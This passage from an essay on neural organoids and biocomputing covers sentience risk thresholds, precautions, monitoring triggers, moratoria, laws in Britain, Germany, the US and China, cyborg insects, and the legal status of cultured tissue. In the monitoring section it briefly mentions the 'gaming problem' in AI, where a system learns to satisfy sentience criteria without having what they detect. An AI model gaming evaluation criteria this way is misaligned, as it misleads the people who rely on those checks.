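The probability varies a thousandfold from the top row to the bottom, and this changes the answer even though the machines are the same. No experiment can yet show which row is right. A company that wants to save $10,000 can choose a low probability and a campaigner can choose a high one without either making an arithmetic mistake. The guess about intensity affects the answer just as much.

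An estimate of the chance of suffering must also account for whether a sentient culture would find the pulses unpleasant. It might not mind them, or might even enjoy them. If the chance that it would find them unpleasant were 1 in 4, a 1 in 1,000 chance of sentience would mean a 1 in 4,000 chance of suffering.

An average also leaves out how the risk is spread. Cultures grown and treated in the same way probably all suffer or all feel nothing. In the second row, the company would therefore cause either no rat pain or 200,000 hours of it, rather than the average of 200. Someone could reasonably think that a small chance of such a large harm calls for more caution than the average alone would.

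The calculation is more useful for finding how probable suffering must be to justify the switch. Here the threshold is 1 in 1,000, and people can then argue about whether the probability is higher. If the gentler signal cost only $100 a year, the threshold would be 1 in 100,000. So people who disagree widely about sentience may still agree on cheap precautions.

### Whether tiny probabilities should count

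A critic could object that this method lets tiny probabilities determine decisions. However unlikely it is that a culture can suffer, the expected harm will look serious if there are enough cultures. The same reasoning could require a phone company to consider whether its chips suffer.

Birch shares the concern. He says there are too many possible but very improbable theories of sentience, and they lead to very different practical conclusions. One might imply that the pulses hurt, and another that the silence between them does, so a company that tried to satisfy every theory could not do anything. He would set such theories aside when making practical decisions, without claiming to have disproved them.

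The usual reply, that people are right to act on small probabilities when the harm is great, holds only if the probabilities are based on evidence rather than made up. Few people would board a plane with a 1 in 100,000 chance of crashing, but engineers can estimate that chance from the records of millions of flights. Nobody has such records for neural cultures. Birch's threshold suits this situation because it depends on the evidence for sentience rather than on a numerical probability.

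A threshold still has to go somewhere, and an error in either direction could do harm. *Against the Precautionary Approach to Moral Status* (Żuradzki, 2020) connects the debate to the problem of inductive risk, which is how much evidence to demand before accepting a claim when a mistake could be harmful. With too low a standard, patients may lose treatments in order to protect tissue that feels nothing, but tissue may suffer if researchers wait for too much proof. Birch accepts that calling something a sentience candidate is partly a value judgement. His category of investigation priorities also makes the threshold less abrupt, because a system just below it gets further study.

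### Whether the purpose justifies the risk

Koplin and Savulescu require that the purpose be important and that there be no non-conscious alternative. Research on disease can often meet both conditions. To learn how a mutation changes human neurons, a scientist has to study human neurons, because a silicon chip cannot have the disease.

Computing has more trouble meeting the second requirement. Ordinary software has long played Pong well, and cheap chips already steer robots. If the tissue might suffer, a company would need to explain why it used neurons for a job that silicon does better. At the Asilomar Conference, sceptics wondered whether biocomputing meets any compelling need.

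Defenders could answer that biocomputers may eventually save a great deal of energy, which would be an important purpose. That would be a good argument if someone had shown that they will. Commercial customers may also help pay for equipment that medical researchers use, which supports letting companies rent out tissue that is very unlikely to feel anything. It is a weak reason for using riskier tissue, because companies can sell access to simple cultures instead.

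Another defence is that people already harm animals for unimportant reasons, such as eating meat they do not need or racing horses for entertainment. To be consistent, they might have to tolerate a computer game that carried a small risk of suffering. But many people think these practices are wrong or need reform, and a new industry can avoid a doubtful practice more easily than an old one can give it up.

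Computing also has less need than medicine for tissue that might be sentient. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics suggests that a study's aims could make an organoid more likely to be a sentience candidate, citing research that tries to reproduce responses to pain as an example. A team looking for a new painkiller may therefore have a good reason to build the circuits that cause most concern, but an engineer who wants tissue to steer a robot does not.

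If a culture feels nothing, using it for a game harms it no more than using it for medicine, although the donor may still object. For tissue that might plausibly suffer, a test of purpose would work only if suppliers asked customers what they planned to do with it. The Nuffield Council reports that FinalSpark does not require its users to disclose their plans.

### Caps on size and age

A limit on the number of neurons would be easy to check, but size is a poor guide to sentience. Engineers could also easily avoid a limit for each dish by connecting several small organoids into one network. A better rule would limit the total number of neurons that exchange signals and be stricter for tissue with several brain regions.

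It might be better to review tissue when it reaches an age limit than to destroy it. Researchers who study diseases of later life need old organoids, and a six-month limit could end their work. The same limit would currently affect a computing company much less, because most of its cultures die by then anyway, but it would matter more if the company learned to keep trained cultures alive for years. A short limit also means growing more cultures to do the same work, which would be a bad policy if death harmed them.

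### Gentler signals and fewer brain regions

Avoiding aversive training signals is difficult because nobody knows which signals are aversive, if any are. DishBrain's cultures also learned less well when silence replaced the unpredictable pulses. A more practical step would be to find the weakest and shortest signal that still works. This would take extra experiments and might mean slower learning for customers, but it would reduce the harm if the pulses turned out to be unpleasant.

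Leaving out certain brain regions is probably the most useful safeguard for computing. The brainstem plays a role in nearly all serious theories of sentience, so a company that kept brainstem tissue and artificial substitutes for it out of its machines would reduce the risk under many theories at once. Leaving out pain pathways would help too. These limits would hardly restrict computing today, because most biocomputers use flat cultures without any of these regions, but they could seriously hinder medicine, since researchers who study pain need those pathways.

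Koplin and Savulescu suggest that gene editing might reduce an organoid's capacity for consciousness or pain. In principle, this would remove the moral problem while keeping the tissue useful. But researchers would need to know which genes to change, and without a test for sentience they could not tell whether the change had worked.

### Monitoring and review

Participants at Asilomar proposed comparing organoids with animals whose abilities scientists know, and tracking signs such as sustained rhythmic activity and responses to stimuli. They also wanted agreement on which combinations of size, complexity and function would trigger a compulsory ethics review. *Neural Organoids and the Precautionary Principle* (Birch and Browning, 2020) similarly argues that neurological "warning signs" should lead to proportionate protection.

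For a biocomputer, the triggers might include:

- adding a brainstem, a thalamus or a pathway for pain
- cycles of sleep and waking that the software did not impose
- lasting memory from one session to the next
- a sharp rise in the complexity of the tissue's response to a test pulse

None of these would prove sentience, and the third would happen in any biocomputer that worked well, but the company can use them to decide beforehand when to look more closely. It should also agree beforehand what happens next, such as stopping the stimulation until outside reviewers have examined the recordings. Otherwise it will have to decide how seriously to take a warning when acting on it has already become expensive.

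The machines record neural activity anyway, so monitoring them would be fairly cheap. Paying independent experts to study the recordings would cost more, and false alarms would interrupt customers' work. A company could also suppress a warning sign, such as a suspicious rhythm, without making the tissue any less likely to feel. This is the reverse of what Birch calls the "gaming problem" in artificial intelligence, where a system or its designer learns the criteria and satisfies them without the system having what they are meant to detect.

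### A moratorium

A moratorium, or temporary ban, needs a clear scope and a condition for ending it. Birch wants any ban to target particular types of organoid. A reasonable version for computing would forbid companies to sell or rent machines containing tissue that met the brainstem rule, but allow medical research on such tissue after review. No product on sale is known to contain such tissue, so the ban would initially cost almost nothing.

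A ban would be harder to introduce once such a product exists, because by then the company would have customers and investors. Birch makes a related argument about artificial intelligence, that regulation should be stricter than present technology requires, to allow for how the technology could credibly develop. He calls this the run-ahead principle. He also proposes licences for companies whose work creates even a small risk of artificial sentience, on condition that they follow a code of practice and are open about what they do. Regulators could easily apply both ideas to neural tissue.

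The moratorium would be hard to end. If it must stay in place until there is a reliable test for sentience, it could last for decades, and Kagan and colleagues expect that finding better tests will require more advanced neural cultures. Allowing reviewed research would help researchers find those tests. Reconsidering the ban on a fixed schedule, perhaps every three years, would also force its supporters to defend it again.

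### What too much caution would cost

Koplin and Savulescu favour overestimating an organoid's abilities only if all else is equal. Usually it is not, because precautions burden other people. Researchers have used organoids to study how the Zika virus damages the fetal brain and to find a possible drug for Timothy syndrome. At Asilomar, advocates for families affected by conditions such as Rett syndrome and severe autism wanted enough oversight to prevent a scandal that could stop the research, but did not want the research to slow down.

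Excessive caution could also harm animals. Birch notes that the number of animals used in research has risen drastically over the past fifty years, despite wide agreement that scientists should replace them where they can. The Nuffield Council explains that testing drugs on organoids could narrow the list of compounds that researchers then test on animals. If a strict rule delayed such testing to protect tissue that almost certainly feels nothing, rats would suffer instead.

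Organoid research can still require animals. Transplant experiments increase the number needed, and many laboratories grow organoids in Matrigel, a gel made from mouse tumour cells. The Nuffield Council cites an estimate that one mouse yields enough gel for 64 to 192 organoids. A company that used Matrigel and replaced 7,000 organoids a year would therefore need about 36 to 110 mice, and there is little doubt that mice can suffer. Switching to an animal-free gel might prevent more suffering than any change to the training signals.

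Replacing animals with brain tissue would also achieve little if the tissue could suffer. In *Jonathan Birch*, a Species Unite podcast interview, Birch worries that "you've just replaced one sentient being with another". The concern is reasonable for an assembloid with a brainstem, but much less so for the simple cultures that could already replace animals in some drug tests.

Broad limits on medical organoids could hurt many people by delaying a new painkiller, which is a strong argument against such limits. It is a weak argument for leaving computing unrestricted, because keeping brainstem tissue out of a games machine would not harm patients and would spare the company an unnecessary risk.

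## Which laws and guidelines apply

No British law regulates neural organoids, so a British company would not need a special licence to put brainstem tissue in a games machine. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics found laws that cover a donor's blood before the tissue exists and laws that cover an animal that receives the tissue, but none that cover the tissue itself. Research law does not protect cyborg insects, because it covers some animals but not insects.

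### A biocomputer in Britain

Suppose a woman in Leeds gives blood for research. A British laboratory turns some of it into a stem cell line, a start-up grows neurons from the line on a chip, and a customer in Texas rents the chip to play Doom.

In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, the Human Tissue Act 2004 covers the blood. The Human Tissue Authority licenses places that store "relevant material" for research, which means anything containing human cells except eggs and sperm. The Act also requires the donor's consent for the purposes it lists, which include research into disorders or the functioning of the human body. It is unclear whether collecting blood purely to build a computer would count.

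The Act excludes material created outside the human body, so it stops applying once the laboratory has made the stem cell line. The line and the neurons grown from it are human cells with the donor's whole genome, but they formed in a dish. A laboratory may therefore need a licence to store blood samples for research, but it does not need one to keep living neurons grown from the line.

This gap seems to be an accident of timing. Parliament passed the Act in 2004 in response to scandals over hospitals keeping organs, two years before scientists first reprogrammed a mouse cell. The Nuffield Council points out that lawmakers had no reason to think about neural organoids at the time.

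A start-up that used embryonic stem cells would face one more check. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 covers research on the embryo but not the cell line made from it. Laboratories must deposit such lines in the UK Stem Cell Bank, whose committee reviews proposals to use them. But the bank isn't a statutory regulator, and it doesn't review the use of reprogrammed cells like those from Leeds. Medicines regulators would be involved only if somebody wanted to use the tissue as a treatment.

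When the customer in Texas starts the game, only general laws apply, such as those on contracts and laboratory safety. No authority is responsible for checking what the neurons are used for or whether the tissue has become more complex since the company grew it.

### Germany, the United States and China

German law strictly regulates the use of embryos but has few rules on reprogrammed cells. Researchers may use embryonic stem cell lines only if they are imported and were made before 1 May 2007, and the Robert Koch Institute, a federal health agency, decides on each project. A games company would presumably struggle to get permission, but it could avoid the rule by reprogramming skin or blood cells instead. Germany's national academy of sciences, the Leopoldina, considers the rules adequate for current organoids in a dish. It recommends continued monitoring and specialised ethics review for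 transplants into animal brains.

In the United States, the rules depend largely on who funds the research. Federally funded work is subject to rules about embryonic stem cells and to committee review of consent and animal welfare. Organoids made from reprogrammed cells are largely unregulated at the federal level, and many of the remaining conditions don't apply to privately funded work. In an interview with Lius in *Human Neural Organoid Research Needs Better Regulation*, Stanford law professor Hank Greely explains that this gap exists because separate committees review research on people and research on animals, and an organoid is neither.

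China has gone furthest in writing guidelines. In April 2025 a national ethics committee there issued what the Nuffield Council believes are the first guidelines in the world specifically about organoids. They call for specialised ethics committees and for consent that lets donors opt in again when research takes an unexpected direction. They also call for researchers to monitor neural organoids for signs of consciousness using several methods, including recordings of electrical activity. However, they set no numerical thresholds, so laboratories would still have to judge for themselves whether the activity they recorded was cause for concern.

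Rules written for organoids may also not cover most biocomputers, because a company could reasonably argue that a flat culture is not an organoid. This gap does little harm if flat cultures feel nothing, but donors have the same interest in what happens to their cells whether the cells grow flat or in a ball.

### A cyborg cockroach

Britain's Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 protects living non-human vertebrates and cephalopods, such as octopuses and squid. A British scientist who wanted to steer rats with implanted electrodes would need a personal licence, a project licence and a licensed laboratory. An ethics body would review the plan first. The scientist would also have to consider whether she could replace the rats, use fewer of them or make the procedure less painful.

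If she put the electrodes in a cockroach instead, she would need none of these licences. She could operate on hundreds of cockroaches a day without telling anyone how she anaesthetised them or what happened to them afterwards.

A later law, the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022, set up a committee that examines how government policy affects animals. The Act recognises crabs and lobsters as sentient, along with vertebrates and cephalopods, but it did not add crabs and lobsters to the licensing system for experiments.

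| Subject | Licence needed for painful experiments in Britain | Counted as sentient under the 2022 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Rat | Yes | Yes |
| Octopus | Yes | Yes |
| Crab | No | Yes |
| Cockroach | No | No |
| Neural culture | No | No |

The evidence does not explain very well why the law treats crabs and cockroaches differently. Crabs gained recognition partly because of a review that used eight criteria. Gibbons and her colleagues used very similar criteria in their review of insects and found that adult cockroaches met six. Ministers could add cockroaches without a new Act of Parliament, since both laws let them include more invertebrates by regulation. They used this power in 1993 to bring the common octopus under the law on experiments.

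Extending the licensing system to every insect would heavily burden geneticists, who use enormous numbers of fruit flies. A form for each experiment might slow useful research without helping many flies. A rule limited to surgery and implanted electrodes would avoid most of that burden and still cover the procedures most likely to cause pain. Critics could still call it inconsistent to license surgery on a cockroach when anyone is allowed to poison one at home. But most people accept the purpose of pest control, and a licensing system would require cyborg engineers to show that their work has an acceptable purpose too.

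European Union law on animal experiments covers vertebrates and cephalopods, so it does not apply to the cockroaches that carry cameras being developed by the German company SWARM Biotactics. Germany's Animal Welfare Act has a general rule against causing an animal pain, suffering or harm without good reason, and this rule is not limited to vertebrates. However, the Act's licensing of experiments and its criminal penalty for cruelty do not cover insects.

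The US Animal Welfare Act excludes rats and mice bred for research. A separate public health policy protects them, but only at institutions that take certain federal money or agree to follow it. A private company that does neither could therefore steer laboratory rats without being subject to the act or the policy, although state cruelty laws might still apply.

The law can protect a cockroach's surroundings more than the cockroach itself. British wildlife law makes it an offence to release a non-native animal into the wild, so an engineer who lost a Madagascar hissing cockroach in a field could be breaking the law.

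### The international stem cell guidelines

The International Society for Stem Cell Research publishes the most widely used guidelines for work with stem cells. Under the 2021 version, some research only has to be reported to a committee, some needs specialised review, and some is forbidden. According to the Asilomar Conference report, organoid research in a dish only has to be reported, however complex the tissue is. A flat culture and an assembloid of 20 brain regions would therefore get the same treatment unless somebody put the tissue into an animal.

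The society updated the guidelines in 2025, but the changes concerned models of human embryos. The guidelines still say that there is no evidence of consciousness or pain perception in organoids, and that researchers should watch for ethical issues as the tissue becomes more complex. Some Asilomar participants doubted that the society would revise this part often enough, because it had made only three substantial revisions in 18 years. Several also thought that questions about sentience might be outside its expertise.

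The guidelines are not law and rely on other institutions to give them force. University committees use them to review projects, funders require or encourage researchers to follow them, and journals check that papers comply. This works well for university scientists who have grants and want to publish. A company that uses investors' money and keeps its results private may face none of these checks. The Nuffield Council similarly warns that private-sector research may not have established ethics review.

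The rules are even harder to apply to remote customers. A university team that rents an organoid and publishes the results will have to meet a journal's requirements. But because the team never handles the cells, its own ethics committee may not realise that there is anything to review, and a hobbyist has no committee at all. The rental company could solve much of this problem by making compliance a condition of the contract. FinalSpark already decides whom to admit to its platform, so it would have to change little else to ask applicants what they plan to do.

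### The call for an international process

In November 2025 Sergiu Pașca, Greely and 15 other scientists and scholars published an article in *Science* that called for a "continuing international process to watch, and to guide, the progress of this field". They wanted guidance that could change with the science, and central monitoring because laboratories in different countries work together. They also proposed that scientists cooperate to find out what the public thinks.

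The group met in 2024 to write ethical recommendations but began to doubt whether it had the knowledge or the legitimacy to do so. It therefore asked for a process instead of proposing detailed rules. That was modest and probably wise, but it left companies with nothing specific to follow. Lius, in her account of the article, mentions biocomputing as a use that could disturb donors.

The Asilomar Conference met days later with a wider group, including patient advocates and journalists. Its 2026 report proposes five functions for an international system:

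- watching publications, conferences and funding for signs of new abilities
- bringing scientists, ethicists, patients and officials together regularly
- writing practical guidance on review, consent, animal welfare and communication
- advising local ethics committees on difficult cases
- studying public attitudes and helping the public take part in decisions

Watching the field may be the most useful of these, because nobody currently knows how much organoid research is going on. One working group noted that no central record exists. The history of gene editing also suggests that a single report is not enough. After 2015, several organisations studied the ethics of editing human embryos, but according to one participant, few, if any, still pay regular attention to the subject.

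The Asilomar report raises good questions about biocomputing, such as whether donors should give separate consent and what moral status a hybrid of organoid and machine might have, but it leaves most of them open. Its recommended guidelines would cover consent for "novel applications", which presumably includes computing, but its list of topics does not include how long a company may keep tissue or what signals the company may send to it. The report also raises the concern that organoids could help someone develop biological weapons against the nervous system, but it does not discuss using neurons to control a weapon.

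The report recommends a two- to three-year process to draft the guidelines and set up monitoring, and recommends that the process involve industry more. Nobody has decided who would run the system or pay for it afterwards. Greely told Undark that most people at the conference seemed to want something to look at the field, but there was no obvious consensus on what "looking at" meant.

### The Nuffield Council's recommendations

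The Nuffield Council's proposals are more specific because they concern one country. The Council thinks it would be premature to bring neural organoids under an Act of Parliament, mainly because they lack the biological complexity that might indicate sentience. It also knows of no other evidence that they currently need legal protection. It wants the government to keep the question under review and to prepare ways of regulating new biotechnologies quickly.

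In the meantime, the Council's nine recommendations rely on guidance and record-keeping. It wants British research institutions, including companies, to log every project that makes or uses neural organoids, and to update the record if the plans change. Biobanks, funders and regulators should discuss collecting this information nationally. Research funders should pay for studies of public opinion. The Home Office should revise its 2016 guidance on putting human material into animals, which is based on a 2011 report written before researchers were making neural organoids. The Council also wants better consent forms, limits on sending tissue abroad and more careful public communication.

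The logging rule is the most relevant to computing. If a British company followed it, there would at least be a record that the neurons from Leeds had become part of a games machine. But the Council admits that without a new law nobody can make an institution send information to a national register. None of the nine recommendations is specifically about biocomputing, and a company could follow them all without finding out its customers' purposes.

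The Nuffield Council on Bioethics also recommended an alliance of regulators, funders, tissue banks and scientists to write British guidance. The Council announced on 29 October 2026, in *New UK Stakeholder Alliance on neural organoid research formed*, that it will lead this group. The members include the Human Tissue Authority, the Health Research Authority and the Home Office unit that licenses animal experiments. The guidance will probably cover consent, animal welfare and what "sentience" should mean for organoids.

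The alliance's scope includes organoids combined with "computational technologies", so biocomputing is less likely to be an afterthought than it was in the nine recommendations. The alliance has yet to write its guidance. British guidance could not require Cortical Labs, which is Australian, or FinalSpark, which is Swiss, to change how they treat the tissue, but it could influence them through British customers and through tissue banks that supply cells.

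These proposals mention animals mainly as hosts for human tissue, so they would not help the cockroach, a cyborg insect with no human cells. Research law does not cover it either.

### Property, a protected thing or a person

Companies already treat cultured neurons as property, and courts have some precedents for doing the same. In *Doodeward v Spence*, a 1908 case about a preserved two-headed fetus, the High Court of Australia held that work and skill could turn part of a human body into something a person can possess. Growing neurons on a chip takes considerable work and skill. The Californian ruling against John Moore also favours companies over donors.

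The argument for treating cultures as property is mostly practical. If nobody owned a culture, a company could not easily sell it, insure it or sue someone who stole it. Patents give control over copies of an invention instead of a particular dish. British rules allow patents on organoids made from reprogrammed cells if they meet the usual tests, but not on inventions that require destroying human embryos. They also exclude inventions whose commercial use would be contrary to public policy or morality, though refusing a patent on this ground would not stop a company from making the machine.

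If the tissue could suffer, the law would need to limit its owner's rights, as it does for owners of animals. Germany's civil code says that animals are not things, but it applies the rules about things to them unless another law says otherwise. A farmer can therefore sell a cow, but torturing it is a crime.

Lawmakers could protect neural tissue by law in the same way. The Nuffield Council mentions proposals to bring organoids under the law on animal research, or to protect them according to the stage of fetal development they resemble. Kataoka and colleagues agree that the principles of animal research would be a reasonable model for sentient organoids, but they point out that those principles require researchers to reduce suffering, and nobody can tell whether a change has done so without some measure of an organoid's welfare. An inspector could check how many organoids a company used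 far more easily than whether it had treated them gently.

The law could also protect organoids because of their human origin. People who regard them as "human things" might want the law to require respectful storage and disposal even if the tissue felt nothing, as it does for human remains. This would protect the feelings of donors and the public, but the comparison with skin cells counts against this rule too.

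A legal person can have its own rights and duties, and it need not be human or conscious. Companies are legal persons, and in 2017 New Zealand gave the same status to the Whanganui River, with human guardians to act for it. So a lack of consciousness would not by itself stop a parliament from making a biocomputer a legal person. Supporters could argue that a guardian might then sue the owner on the tissue's behalf, which nobody can do for a piece of property.

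A legal guardian for a neural culture would not know whether to ask for more stimulation or less, whereas a river's guardians can at least object to pollution. Courts have also refused legal personhood to much stronger candidates. In 2022 New York's highest court rejected a claim that Happy, an elephant in the Bronx Zoo, had a right to be released, although nobody seriously doubted that she had a rich mental life.

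Making the whole hybrid a legal person would raise further problems. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that lawmakers consider a status of "electronic person" for advanced robots, so that the robots themselves could be responsible for damage. Many robotics experts objected, partly because manufacturers might escape blame. A company whose neuron-controlled drone hurt someone might escape blame in the same way. The law could also protect the wrong thing. If the tissue could suffer but the law recognised only the machine, an owner could replace the dead neurons every few months without legally harming anyone.

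It seems right to classify today's neural cultures as property, and there is no good case for treating them as persons. If tissue becomes a sentience candidate, the best model is to classify it as a protected thing, because lawmakers can then increase the protection as the evidence improves without first deciding that a dish of neurons is a person.

### Voluntary guidance or a statute

The Nuffield Council argues that statutes change more slowly than the science, and that a law written for one technology can fail to cover the next. For example, cell reprogramming made the boundaries of the Human Tissue Act look arbitrary within a few years. A law written for organoids today might use a definition that excludes flat cultures or tissue nobody has made yet.

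Laws passed in a panic can also do damage. Greely recalls in Undark that after Dolly the sheep was cloned, countries and American states began to ban human cloning long before anyone had cloned a human embryo. A similar reaction to a games machine built with neural tissue could restrict laboratories that study epilepsy. Most Asilomar working groups wanted "light touch" guidance for such reasons, and they feared that scientists would ignore or resent a bureaucratic system.

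These are good arguments against a broad law on organoid research. They are less convincing about companies, because guidance works best on people who already have a reason to follow it. A university that ignored the alliance's advice might lose grants, while a start-up with private investors might lose only a little goodwill. Following the advice could also put the start-up at a disadvantage if its competitors ignored it.

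The Nuffield Council's case for waiting also depends heavily on sentience. But Parliament passed the Human Tissue Act to deal with missing consent, and donors can have a similar complaint even if the neurons grown from their cells feel nothing. The Council accepts that present concerns echo those behind the Act and that the gap may become unsustainable. Its best reply would be that most stem cell donors did agree to something, whereas many of the hospital patients' families had not. It could add that no comparable scandal has occurred. Those points make the matter less urgent, but it would be odd to wait for another scandal before acting, since the last one led to the Act.

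A short law aimed at commerce would be better than simply removing the Act's exclusion, which would bring every human cell line in every medical laboratory under the Act. The law could require anyone who sells or rents human neurons for computing to register, keep proof that the donor's consent covers this use, and record what customers say they are using the neurons for. It would need no definition of sentience, would apply to flat cultures as well as organoids, and would hardly affect medical research. Two companies dominate the market, so registration would be a small burden now.

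Rules about the tissue itself change more often, so they fit better in guidance, at least while sentience remains so unlikely. Parliament could let ministers make parts of that guidance binding if the evidence changed, just as they can already extend protection to more invertebrates. Critics worry that ministers may use such powers with too little debate in Parliament. But the octopus's protection did not reach other cephalopods until 2013, which suggests that ministers are more likely to leave the powers unused. A fixed date for reviewing the evidence would reduce that risk.
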